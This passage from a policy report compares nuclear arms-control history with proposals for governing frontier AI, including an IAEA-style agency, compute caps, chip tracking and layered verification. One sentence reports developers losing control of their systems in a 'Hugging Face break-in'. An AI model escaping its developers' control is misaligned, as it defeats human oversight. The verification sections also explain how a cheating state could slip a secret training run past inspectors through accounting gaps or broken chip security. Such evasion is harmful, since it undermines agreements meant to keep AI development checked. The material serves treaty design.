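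| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Two missile-defence sites each, later one | Satellites | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| INF Treaty (1987) | No land-based missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | Satellites and inspectors | The United States withdrew in 2019 |
| START I (1991) | 6,000 warheads each, on up to 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers | Satellites, inspectors and exchanges of data | Expired in 2009 |
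| New START (2010) | 1,550 deployed warheads each, on up to 700 long-range missiles and bombers | Satellites, inspectors and exchanges of data | Expired in February 2026 |

SALT I limited launchers but not warheads, so the United States and the Soviet Union fitted missiles with several warheads each. Both complied with the agreement while their arsenals became more destructive, much as the whaling countries had kept to their quotas while whale populations fell. The world's stock of warheads kept growing until 1986, when it reached about 70,000.

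The world's stockpile has since fallen to about 12,000 warheads, nearly nine tenths of them American or Russian. The INF Treaty led directly to the destruction of nearly 2,700 missiles. How much the treaties contributed to the rest of the decline is less certain. The American stockpile shrank by about a quarter between 1967 and 1987, before any treaty required either country to destroy a missile. It then halved between 1989 and 1994, before START I took effect. In the autumn of 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would scrap most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, made similar promises in response. They did this without a treaty or inspectors. The Soviet Union's collapse would have reduced the numbers anyway, as it reduced sulphur dioxide emissions.

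START I may still have had benefits that warhead counts don't measure. It gave each side detailed information about the other's long-range forces, which made cuts less risky. A protocol to the treaty also committed Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan to join the NPT without nuclear weapons. Without the protocol, there might now be 12 nuclear-armed states.

Arms control had aims besides reducing the number of weapons. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer (2018) distinguishes disarmament, stability and advantage, and argues that President Richard Nixon's government pursued all three in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Limits on missile defence could make each side less afraid of losing its ability to retaliate, and could also restrain a rival where it was stronger. A government may therefore consider a treaty successful even if the total number of weapons rises.

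### Why there have been so few agreements

An arms race can make both sides poorer and leave neither much safer, yet rivals rarely agree to stop. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that fear of cheating, the usual explanation, doesn't fully explain this, because a country could remove its rival's fear by letting inspectors look wherever they liked. Countries usually refuse because inspectors who can see enough to verify a treaty may also see enough to help an enemy attack.

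Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. If the first state cheats and the second finds out, the second withdraws the reward it was offering for compliance. Without inspectors, a deal can hold only if the expected loss from being caught is at least as large as the expected gain from cheating:

**d × [s + t(1 − s)] × R ≥ d × s × G − k**

As before, d is the weight a government gives to the next round. In each round, s is the chance that a secret programme succeeds, and t is the chance that the other side detects a programme that hasn't yet succeeded. The other side always learns of a programme that succeeds. R is the largest reward on offer, G is the gain from having the new weapon compared with being punished for cheating, and k is the cost of trying to build it.

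Suppose d is 0.9, R is 1, G is 4 and k is 0.1. If a secret programme has a 20 per cent chance of success each round, the deal needs at least a 61 per cent chance of detection. If the weapon takes longer to build and the chance of success is only 10 per cent, a 21 per cent chance of detection is enough.

This helps explain why the great powers limited battleships between the world wars but not aircraft or armies. Battleships took years to build, and spies and newspapers could easily follow the work. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers quickly, so a limit on air forces would have required inspectors. Britain opposed inspectors, partly because they would have discovered how little war material it had in stock. France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it.

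Inspectors raise t, but a deal must then meet a second condition, which is that what they learn must not strengthen the watching state so much that it would do better to break the agreement and attack, or to press its advantage in an arms race. If no level of access meets both conditions, no deal is possible, even if both countries would be better off with one.

Iraq after 1991 is the clearest example. It had ended its weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to revive them once sanctions ended. To prove this, it would have had to open Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the agency that had hidden the weapons. That agency also protected Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. American intelligence had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact people plotting a coup. Iraq blocked the inspectors, many American officials concluded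 that it had something to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

Zaidi and Dafoe see the same conflict in 1946, when any inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would probably have looked to Stalin like a threat to his survival. The conflict arose again in 2001, when the United States rejected a plan to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. American officials argued that they would miss cheats and expose the secrets of companies and defence laboratories.

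Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics, such as opposition from hawks to any deal. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks are powerful largely because inspectors can rarely get enough access to satisfy them. That is plausible, but it would be easier to accept if we could measure in advance how severe the conflict between inspection and security is. Their three main cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming in two centuries, but they had to judge from the historical record how dangerous each government thought inspections were. Governments can change their views on this quickly, as they did before the INF Treaty.

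### Reykjavik and the INF Treaty

The missiles covered by the INF Treaty sat on launchers that could move at night, so satellites were not enough to verify compliance. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into sensitive American factories.

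From 1986, the negotiators looked for a way to make inspections reveal less. The United States suggested that inspectors monitor only one missile factory, using a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The Soviet Union might still have hidden a few missiles, but probably not enough to matter.

Soviet political leaders also came to see inspections as less dangerous. Coe and Vaynman report that these leaders came to believe the armed forces opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The secrets were much the same as before, but Gorbachev's government cared less about keeping them. The obstacle to inspections therefore depended partly on who was in charge, and not only on the weapons themselves.

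In October 1986 Gorbachev and President Ronald Reagan met in Reykjavik and came close to agreeing to abolish all their nuclear weapons. The talks broke down because Gorbachev wanted to confine Reagan's missile-defence research to the laboratory and Reagan refused. Each man had learned how far the other would go, though the meeting looked like a failure at the time. Early in 1987 Gorbachev agreed to negotiate on medium-range missiles separately from missile defence, and the two leaders signed the INF Treaty that December.

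Trust between the two governments may have mattered less than it seems. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman argues that doubts about a rival can make a deal more attractive. If the rival's politics are changing unpredictably, a treaty with inspections gives a government information it would otherwise lack.

Crises sometimes pushed governments towards agreement and sometimes away from it. The Cuban missile crisis helped bring about the test ban, and India's first nuclear test, in 1974, led exporters of nuclear technology to tighten their rules. But after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, President Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on SALT II, the successor to SALT I, and the United States never ratified the treaty. Relying on a crisis to produce agreement would also be rash, since the Cuban crisis could easily have ended in nuclear war.

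### What has lapsed

Most of the limits on American and Russian weapons are now gone. The Dutch research centre HCSS (2024) describes the arms control system as in disarray. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019 after Russia violated it, and in 2020 it left the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. Russia left Open Skies a year later. In 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START.

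New START was the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. It was due to expire in February 2021, but the Biden administration and Russia extended it for five years (CSBA, *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*). The treaty allowed only one extension, so it expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor.

A new agreement would be harder to design than the old ones because China's arsenal now matters too. It nearly doubled between 2020 and 2025, to about 600 warheads, and no treaty limits its size. The Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START* discusses ways to bring China and the other recognised nuclear powers into talks. Ukraine's experience could also discourage countries from disarming. Russia promised in 1994 to respect Ukraine's borders when Ukraine gave up its warheads, but invaded twenty years later.

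In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025) argues that these failures were inevitable, because the United States wants to preserve the existing order and its rivals want to overturn it, which makes meaningful arms control impossible. His argument fits the last decade well. It explains 1987 less well, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles and let each other's inspectors watch, even though their aims were opposed.

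The inspections have stopped as well. Under New START, each country could inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year. The visits ended in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Each country can still count the other's silos and submarines by satellite, but satellite images can't show how many warheads each missile carries.

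## How far does the nuclear comparison apply to AI?

Despite the decline of arms control, the heads of AI companies still point to nuclear institutions as models. Sam Altman said in New Delhi in February 2026 that the world "may need something like the IAEA" to coordinate AI, according to the Independent on Saturday (2026). In July he named the agency again, along with aviation safety rules and international financial standards, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). But AI only partly resembles nuclear weapons, so the history of arms control is an imperfect guide to what an AI agreement could achieve. Most of the differences make agreement harder.

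### Nine features compared

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI | Agreement on AI is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical inputs | Enriched uranium or plutonium, which have no substitute | Advanced chips, which better algorithms can partly replace | Harder |
| Copying | Every bomb needs its own material | A trained model is a file | Much harder |
| Visibility of tests | Instruments abroad can detect most explosions | Tests take place inside data centres | Harder |
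| Ownership | Governments | Mostly companies | Easier in some ways, harder in others |
| Civilian value | Modest, and fairly separate from bombs | Very large, and hard to separate from military uses | Harder |
| Strategic value | A first bomb transforms a country's position | Mostly rises by degrees | Easier in some ways, harder in others |
| Speed of change | Decades | Months | Harder |
| Leading actors | Two superpowers | Two countries, with many followers | Similar at the frontier, harder behind it |
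| Main danger | Use by an enemy | Use by an enemy, or an accident by the developer | Easier |

A nuclear bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium. These materials leave traces that inspectors can detect in tiny amounts, as Afina and Lewis (2023) point out in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*. The nearest equivalent for AI is the advanced chip. According to Klyman and Piliero (2024) in *AI and the A-bomb*, the United States and China together have more than two thirds of the world's AI computing power. But chips give off no radiation for inspectors to detect, and developers with better algorithms need fewer of them.

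The biggest difference is how easily people can copy AI models. Intelligence agencies can usually notice a country importing reactors or centrifuges, whereas a single employee could leak a model. Klyman and Piliero add that users can cheaply remove a model's safeguards by training it a little further. South Africa was able to dismantle its bombs, but nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

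In 1963, the superpowers could not agree on how to check for underground nuclear tests, even though nuclear explosions shake the ground. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) opens its warnings for AI with this dispute. AI training is harder to detect than a nuclear test. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show whether it is training a frontier model or serving videos.

Private ownership makes AI harder to govern in some ways and easier in others. In 2023 companies built 51 notable AI models and governments built two, according to Klyman and Piliero. McNamara (2024) notes in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* that profit and safety may conflict, and that a government hoping to lead in AI will hesitate to regulate the companies it depends on. But companies have to obey courts, which states often don't. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024)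 observe in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* that even countries with little AI of their own can fine a multinational billions of dollars, though they doubt that governments will leave companies in charge once the military stakes are clear.

Restricting AI would also mean giving up more benefits than restricting nuclear technology does. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and power stations can run without bomb-grade fuel. AI has no similar separation between peaceful and harmful uses, because the model that helps a chemist design a drug could help a terrorist design a nerve agent.

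A country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, and even a crude one changes how its enemies treat it. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI is more like an engine, whose value rises with its performance. That leaves no obvious threshold at which to set a limit. It also means that a rival who cheats a little gains only a little, which gives the other side time to respond. This would no longer hold if a breakthrough gave its owner a lasting lead, a possibility the essay calls unproven.

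McNamara estimates that governments needed about 25 years to negotiate and implement a non-proliferation treaty after the first bombs. AI changes too fast for a treaty to take that long. If better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given model every year, then after ten years a developer could stay within a fixed limit on computing power and build a model that would take about a thousand times that limit today. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a faster rate of improvement for image recognition.

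Klyman and Piliero consider AI far more decentralised than nuclear weapons, which is true of AI in general. But the most capable models come mainly from two countries, just as two countries hold the largest nuclear arsenals. Models one generation behind are more widespread, and many are free to download.

The last row favours AI, because a government that makes its AI safer also protects its own citizens from accidents, whereas one that limited its bombs was mostly making a concession to its enemy. It should want its rival to be careful too. Klyman and Piliero recall that the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a weapon, and they suggest sharing AI safety technology in the same way. But explaining a complicated safety technology can reveal secrets about the system it protects. A government must also believe in the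 danger. Afina and Lewis wrote in 2023 that there was no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI. Developers have since lost control of their systems on a small scale, in the Hugging Face break-in, but there has been no AI disaster comparable to Hiroshima.

Five of the nine features make agreement harder and only one clearly makes it easier, but how much each matters depends on the kind of agreement. Easy copying would do serious damage to a treaty meant to stop AI from spreading, and less damage to a treaty between the leaders in AI about what they build next.

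### What researchers take from nuclear history

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for articles and reports in English, then checked their reference lists for more. Each work had to focus on AI risks or governance and explicitly use the nuclear case. Hatz excluded works that engaged too little with nuclear history or theory, made no recommendations, or only proposed extending existing law to particular uses such as AI weapons. The 43 works are therefore not a representative sample of opinion on whether the comparison is sound, because a short paper dismissing it would probably have been excluded.

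The works fall into four categories:

- **Early development.** These studies cover the years when scientists first saw that a bomb was possible and governments first tried to control it. One of them, by the philosopher Toby Ord, notes that Soviet spies got into even the wartime bomb project. Ord concludes that developers can't count on secrecy to give them time for safety work at the last minute.
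- **Security and strategy.** These works apply ideas such as arms races and deterrence to competition over AI.
- **International institutions and agreements.** Proposals for an "IAEA for AI" belong here, as do studies of arms control treaties.
- **Domestic safety rules.** These works borrow from the regulation of nuclear power. One idea is that developers should have to show that a risk is below a set threshold before they proceed.

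Hatz accepts most of the differences that critics list, but argues that the comparison can be useful even if AI doesn't closely resemble nuclear technology. The comparison provides concepts, shows which mistakes to avoid, and makes bold proposals easier to discuss because governments once took similar ones seriously.

The first of these uses is the most convincing. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction into "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which rivals deter each other from seeking dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's data centres. Comparing the two ideas exposes a weakness in the new one, because nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everyone can see, whereas a government would have to sabotage a data centre based on a guess about what was inside.

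Washington and Beijing have so far agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel. Because these set no limits and include no verification, War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classes them as confidence-building measures, a term from nuclear history for voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other. Arms control would be too high a standard for judging the channel.

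The nuclear comparison also offers useful warnings. The Baruch Plan, for example, shows that a rival will reject a deal that seems to lock in the other side's lead. The comparison gives weaker support to bold proposals. Governments did discuss handing atomic energy to an international authority, but that shows only that a crisis can lead them to consider such an idea.

### The critics and the chip chokepoint

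Critics mostly object to copying nuclear institutions. AI Frontiers describes the non-proliferation system as essentially an export cartel, which can work only if its members control something that outsiders can't get elsewhere. It argues that chips probably don't qualify, because smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips into China, Chinese manufacturers may eventually catch up, and better algorithms could make the best chips less important.

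Supporters of chip controls reply that chips are still the best physical chokepoint for AI. Data and algorithms are nearly impossible to control, while very few companies can make the most advanced chips. Lennart Heim, who studies computing power, told CyberScoop in 2023 that chips were not an ideal basis for governance but were the best available (*Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?*). In a study included in Hatz's review, Mauricio Baker concludes that verifying an AI agreement could become about as manageable as verifying past nuclear ones if governments concentrate on chips and develop the methods early. In another, Sastry and colleagues support controls on computing power but concede that chips are harder to detect than uranium and that nuclear technology has no equivalent to publishing a finished model.

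Part of this disagreement is about what chip controls should achieve. They can't recall models that people already have, and they probably can't keep a determined country out of AI permanently. But for some years they might restrict who can train the next generation of models. AI Frontiers itself accepts that export controls buy time. Nuclear controls didn't stop Pakistan or North Korea from eventually building weapons either, so delay is a reasonable standard for AI controls as well.

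The critics also propose alternatives. Afina and Lewis suggested approving AI products in stages, as regulators do with new medicines. They also suggested an international scientific body like the climate panel, and the UN has since created one. Klyman and Piliero would limit what states do with AI instead of what they possess. They cite the 1972 US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, which restricts dangerous manoeuvres but not the ships themselves, and they think its rule on advance notice could be adapted to large training runs. They also cite the 2015 promise by Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping not to steal intellectual property through cyberattacks, but that example is less encouraging because American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise within about three years. Rules about behaviour can outlast changes in technology, but secret breaches of them may be no easier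 to detect or punish than breaches of limits on possession.

### An IAEA for AI

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, described one version of the idea to CyberScoop. The agency would control where advanced chips went, license data centres and monitor who trained the most capable models. In return, countries would get easier access to those models for peaceful purposes such as scientific research.

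This copies the bargain that makes the IAEA popular. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the charity Longview Philanthropy, says most countries value the agency for its help with things like radiotherapy and power stations. In 2023 he was unsure whether countries would need similar help with AI, because the market seemed likely to spread it anyway. The governments that put capacity-building first at the Geneva dialogue evidently think help is needed.

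Inspection is harder to copy for AI. The IAEA's authority rests on physical measurements, such as counts of centrifuges and traces of nuclear material, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that no equivalent measurements exist for AI capabilities. Without them, an AI agency could have the IAEA's structure but could not establish the facts in the same way. It could count chips, but the number of chips only roughly indicates what a model can do.

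Even an AI agency that copied the IAEA perfectly might miss the main problem. The IAEA's most important inspections are in countries that have promised not to build a bomb, and Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that the great powers have never accepted such intrusive inspections from the IAEA. An AI equivalent would inspect Brazil and South Korea but largely exempt the United States and China, where most frontier developers are.

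The US government does not want such an agency. When Altman and Amodei addressed the UN Security Council in September 2026, Michael Kratsios opposed a global regulator and said cooperation should focus on sharing best practices, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). China's ambassador called for stronger regulation and cross-border cooperation. Amodei asked for a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better verification and a system for reporting serious incidents. These measures are narrower than an agency, and governments could adopt them one at a time. Robichaud argues in the IAEA's defense that nuclear controls began weak and improved after failures such as Iraq, but AI may allow less time for such improvements.

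### Three ways to control a powerful technology

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager sort proposals by who would enforce the rules and by whether the rules apply to a technology's development, spread or use. They think professional norms and national standards can help, but will fail if breaking them brings a large military advantage. That leaves three kinds of deliberate agreement between states, and a fourth possibility in which one country gets so far ahead that it dominates.

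The first is non-proliferation with norms of use, or NPT+. A few countries would keep advanced AI and stop others from acquiring it. They would agree on how to use it and compensate everyone else, perhaps with access to the models over the internet. Great powers would find this relatively easy to accept because it preserves their position and doesn't require inspectors in their laboratories. Occasional cheating would also matter less, since the tenth country to get a weapon changes the balance of power much less than the first. But excluded countries would resent the arrangement, and members would be tempted to supply their friends.

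NPT+ works best if the danger levels off. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each retaliate after any attack, more warheads added little, which made it easier to agree on limits. If every improvement in AI continues to bring a large advantage, the club's members will keep cutting corners to beat each other. This is a serious weakness because the United States and China would both be members. Although NPT+ has the strongest precedent of the options, it would do the least about the race between these two countries.

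The second option is verified restrictions on development, such as a cap on the computing power used to train a model. These could address that race directly, but only if other countries could detect and stop a violation before it changed the balance of power. A ban on all training above a certain size would be easier to check than a rule that tried to separate good uses from bad ones. Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that great powers would accept the necessary inspections. They also warn that a cap could keep rivals level and so tempt each to cheat. Armstrong's race model gives this worry some support, because in it the danger can be greatest when rivals are close.

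An international monopoly, the third option, would revive the idea behind the 1946 plan. One body would develop the most advanced AI, and everyone else would lack the chips to do so. Inspectors would only have to check that nobody else had gathered too many chips, not what each data centre was doing. The body might also build up such a lead that nobody would bother to compete. The obvious danger is that one state might capture the body, or that the body might seize power itself. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest technical "keys", so that no training run could start without the consent of the major powers. They also suggest putting the data centres where any major power could destroy them.

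They regard NPT+ as the most feasible option but conclude that it is too early to say which would work best. In the meantime, they recommend measures that would help with all three, such as tracking advanced chips.

### Have great powers ever given up a weapon they needed?

They are pessimistic about verified restrictions in large part because they find no clear historical example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute.

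Past arms control treaties support the view that great powers accept limits on weapons they have little use for. When they gave up biological weapons in 1972, they already had nuclear ones, and British analysts had judged that germ weapons would add a "negligible additional deterrent effect". The 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit when neither superpower had much use for them there. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences that did not work well, and the United States withdrew once those defences looked more promising.

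Two treaties that the paper mentions only in a list at the end deserve more attention. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is the better counterexample. Battleships were then the main measure of naval power, and nobody had yet shown that aircraft could replace them. The treaty nevertheless capped the size of new battleships and the total battleship tonnage of each of the five leading navies, and it largely stopped battleship construction for ten years. The signatories scrapped or cancelled dozens of ships. However, they kept many of their battleships and put more money into cruisers, which were a partial substitute. Japan left the treaty at the end of 1936. Great powers therefore restrained a central military technology for about 14 years, but they didn't give it up.

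The INF Treaty of 1987 fits the claim better, because the United States and the Soviet Union could still put missiles of the same range on ships and aircraft. But the treaty contradicts another statement in the paper, that there is no precedent for invasive monitoring of the great powers, because it let each country keep inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories for years.

"Ready substitute" is also a loose term, because when a government gives up a weapon, one can nearly always find something in hindsight that did part of the same job. Trager's version of the claim, in CyberScoop, is easier to test because it refers to technologies that the powers themselves see as very important to their security. Historians can look for evidence of that view in documents from the time, like the British assessment of germ weapons.

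The claim is still a reason not to expect the United States or China to give up advanced AI. It applies less to narrower limits. A government might accept a tested frontier model a few months later in place of an untested one now, depending on how much it fears the delay. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider a similar possibility, a future in which developers can build reliably safe systems and would gain little from building any other kind.

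### What aviation and chemical weapons add

Civil aviation shows that governments can agree on safety rules for a technology that private companies run and nearly every country uses. The 1944 Chicago Convention set up common standards, and the United States and other countries with large markets enforce them by refusing entry to airlines that fall short. Airlines and governments also share what they learn from accidents, because nobody gains from another country's crash. This makes aviation a better model than the IAEA for governing accidental harm from AI. But the convention doesn't cover military aircraft, which governments had failed to limit between the world wars. Countries could likewise agree on standards for commercial AI while racing to build military systems.

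The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993, went further than the NPT by imposing the same ban on every member, including the great powers. Its inspectors visit private chemical plants as well as military sites, and by 2023 its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. The ban fits the claim about substitutes, because chemical weapons had become much less useful against well-equipped armies. Syria still used chemical weapons after it joined the convention.

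The convention's definition of a chemical weapon may be more useful for AI. The convention lists particular chemicals, but its ban covers any toxic chemical that someone makes or keeps for a forbidden purpose. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how a small American drug company used AI to search for poisonous molecules and found 40,000 candidates within hours, many of them predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. No list could keep up with that, but the ban would still apply to anyone who made one of the new molecules as a weapon. An AI treaty could similarly define forbidden purposes instead of listing models, since such a list would soon be out of date. Inspectors would then have to judge what a developer intended, which is harder than measuring what it owns.

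## Could an AI agreement be verified and enforced?

To verify a limit on computing power, inspectors would only need to know which chips a developer has and how it uses them, not what it intends. They could probably start counting chips within a year if governments let them in. But nobody yet has a reliable way to confirm what the chips are computing without exposing the developer's secrets, and building one would take years. Governments already have several ways to punish a violator, though most would work better against smaller countries than against the United States or China.

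### One rule, and what an inspector would need to know

Suppose governments agree that nobody may use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model unless the model goes through agreed safety tests. An operation is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Nvidia's H100, an older AI chip that is still common, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If training uses 40 per cent of that capacity, a run at the limit takes about 70 million chip-hours, or a little over three months on 30,000 chips.

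*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) favours limits of this kind because computing power is easy to quantify and the limit applies before a dangerous model exists. Safety tests alone can miss dangers nobody thought to look for. The paper is advocacy, and one of its authors belongs to PauseAI, which campaigns to halt frontier development. Its proposal would block the largest training runs altogether, which goes further than the sample rule.

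To check the sample rule, inspectors would need to answer four questions, which come from a framework by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*:

- Did the developer really do the work it declared?
- Did that work follow the rule, including the safety tests?
- Did any known data centre do large-scale work that nobody declared?
- Does anyone have a hidden data centre, or a large collection of scattered chips?

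A cheat has to get past only one of these checks and will choose the weakest. If inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of catching each of three kinds of violation but only a 20 per cent chance of finding a hidden data centre, their chance of catching a careful cheat is about 20 per cent.

Searching for hidden data centres is unlikely to work well. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, and satellites can't easily tell which ones contain AI chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking the chips instead, because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones. Inspectors could register each chip as it leaves the plant, check random samples at the data centres that bought them, and install cameras there. The millions of chips already in use would be harder to find, since nobody has kept a central record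 of them.

Inspectors would also have trouble telling what the chips in a known data centre are doing, because training a model and answering its users' questions both consist of simple arithmetic. One solution is "compute accounting", in which the operator declares its work, inspectors verify as much of it as they can, and everyone checks whether the unverified chip-hours would be enough for a forbidden training run.

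Small errors in accounting for chip use can leave room for a secret training run. A country with a million H100s has about 2.2 billion chip-hours every three months. If inspectors can account for 95 per cent of them, the remaining 110 million are more than enough for a secret run at the limit. At 99 per cent, 22 million remain, and the same run would take about ten months. Even honest declarations can be misleading, because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. A run that needs 10²⁵ operations on paper might use 1.5 × 10²⁵ in practice.

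### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues sort the available methods into six layers. One relies on the AI chips, two on devices that inspectors attach to the chips, and three on people. Any one layer, if fully developed, could be enough to answer all four questions.

The most thorough layer uses security features inside the chips. A chip that runs only approved system software could keep a signed record of every job. It could also test a model in a protected area and release only the result, so inspectors would learn very little beyond whether the developer had complied. Britain's AI Security Institute has used early versions of this technology in a pilot with Anthropic. However, researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken similar security features, and manufacturers usually can't fix a hardware flaw after making the chip. Replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would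 cost $120 billion.

Network taps record a random sample of the data passing between chips. Chips that train a large model together exchange a lot of data, so the sample could reveal work that doesn't match the declaration. The data is sensitive, so a secured computer would have to analyse it without showing it to the inspectors. Technicians could add simple taps to existing data centres, but the best ones would require changes to advanced equipment next to the chips. Precise monitoring might need a tap for every chip, which would mean millions of taps.

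Sensors could instead measure the chips' power use, temperature or electromagnetic emissions. The readings reveal little about a model, but they can show that the chips are working harder than the declared jobs require. To confirm that those jobs were real, inspectors would re-run random parts of them on separate computers, for which they would need confidential access to the developer's code and model. The sensors can be simple, and one per rack of servers might be enough if inspectors accept larger errors. Methods for analysing the readings are less ready than the sensors, because researchers still don't have a dependable way to recognise a fabricated declaration.

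Whistleblower programmes need no new technology and cost little. Employees could see some of what their employer had declared, meet inspectors regularly, and report lies anonymously or for a reward. If the programme limited reports to violations, inspectors would learn few other secrets. Large projects have many potential whistleblowers. The published credits list 287 contributors for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3, and 1,254 for Gemini. But a government could restrict a secret project to a few loyal people, and even fewer would need to know about it if AI did more of the work.

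Interviews are also cheap and available now. Inspectors would question employees on agreed subjects and look for inconsistencies, so employees could reveal a violation without meaning to. The better employees are at lying, the less well this works. Better lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues don't recommend developing them because the technology could be abused.

National intelligence agencies already exist and can investigate all four questions without the other side's permission. The IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from them. But spying can collect far more than a treaty requires, and other countries can't easily check what an agency claims to have found. Baker and colleagues suggest that countries with weaker agencies could rely on the United States and China to watch each other, though this would work only as long as both wanted violations exposed.

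Baker and colleagues call the six layers largely independent, which would make several imperfect layers strong in combination. Three independent layers that each had a 50 per cent chance of detecting a violation would together have an 88 per cent chance. But the three of the six that rely on people are probably less independent, because keeping a project small and secret weakens them all. Combining one of them with a technical layer would be better, since a government that tampered with chips or sensors would need accomplices, who might talk.

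### How soon could these methods be ready?

Scher and Thiergart rate how feasible each method is and estimate how long it would take to design and introduce. "High" means they know of no major technical obstacle. "Medium" means some invention is necessary, but fewer than 200 experts could probably manage it in a year. Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of the ratings and assume political will like that in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates 20 mechanisms on a different scale, from "currently deployable" to "speculative". On that scale, "near-term" means a method needs engineering but no fundamental research.

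| Method | Scher and Thiergart's estimate | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting data centres and counting chips | High, under 1 year | Currently deployable |
| Registry of chips and their owners | High, under 1 year | Near-term |
| Locating chips by how long their signals take | High, 2–4 years | Near-term in software; secure hardware needs research |
| Limiting data flow between groups of chips | High, under 1 year | Near-term with outside equipment; speculative inside chips |
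| Re-running parts of declared work | Medium, 1–5 years | Needs research |
| Secure processor beside each AI chip | Medium, 2–5 years | Needs research |

The papers disagree most about limits on data flow. Under such a limit, each group of 128 chips in a data centre might have fast connections within the group but slow ones to the outside. The chips could still answer users' questions in text, but the groups could not exchange enough data to train a large model together. Scher and Thiergart think this may be one of the most effective methods if governments need an agreement soon, because inspectors would not have to see any code. Ansari quotes Al Ramiah and colleagues' warning that the method's long-term value is "increasingly questionable", since large-scale training can now work with about a hundredth of the bandwidth it once needed.

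Part of this disagreement comes from rating different things. Scher and Thiergart rate ordinary networking equipment monitored by inspectors and cameras, while Ansari's lowest rating is for limits built into chips. But the doubt about how long the method would remain useful applies to both versions, so the method looks more like a stopgap than a foundation for a lasting treaty.

Estimates of how long new, more secure chips would take also differ. Scher and Thiergart expect two to five years, including time to replace much of the existing stock. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for widespread use, or five and a half to eight years in total.

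Scher and Thiergart think whistleblowers and interviews are likely to be effective, but Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective they would be. The Soviet biological weapons programme supports the more cautious view, because 17 years passed before an insider revealed its scale to the West.

In the most optimistic paper, Al Ramiah and colleagues say that credible mechanisms already exist, though they accept that some are not ready for use. Ansari finds that the methods a treaty needs most are the least mature. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because the existing methods mostly show where chips are, while the missing ones would show what the chips are being used for.

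Agreement among the papers is weaker evidence than it seems. Al Ramiah and colleagues take most of their mechanisms from Scher and Thiergart, who drew on Baker and colleagues' work before its release. Ansari's ratings come from a review of published research, not new tests. Baker and colleagues' paper has not been formally peer reviewed, and they say many of the technologies still need to be built or tested against determined attackers.

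### Can inspectors check a model without seeing it?

Verification would need much less technology if inspectors could read all of a developer's code. But the code and the trained model are among the developer's most valuable secrets, and Scher and Thiergart think governments might one day guard them as closely as the locations of nuclear weapons. Coe and Vaynman found the same conflict between inspection and security in arms control.

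The main way around it is to limit how much information the inspectors can take away. Baker and colleagues describe a "trusted cluster", a small group of computers that the two sides guard together. The inspecting country supplies the chips and makes sure nobody tampers with them, so it can trust the results. The inspected country controls the surrounding building and checks everything that leaves it. The computers could then run a full set of tests on a secret model, and the inspectors might learn only whether it passed or failed. The missile-factory sensor that the United States suggested in 1986 worked on a similar principle.

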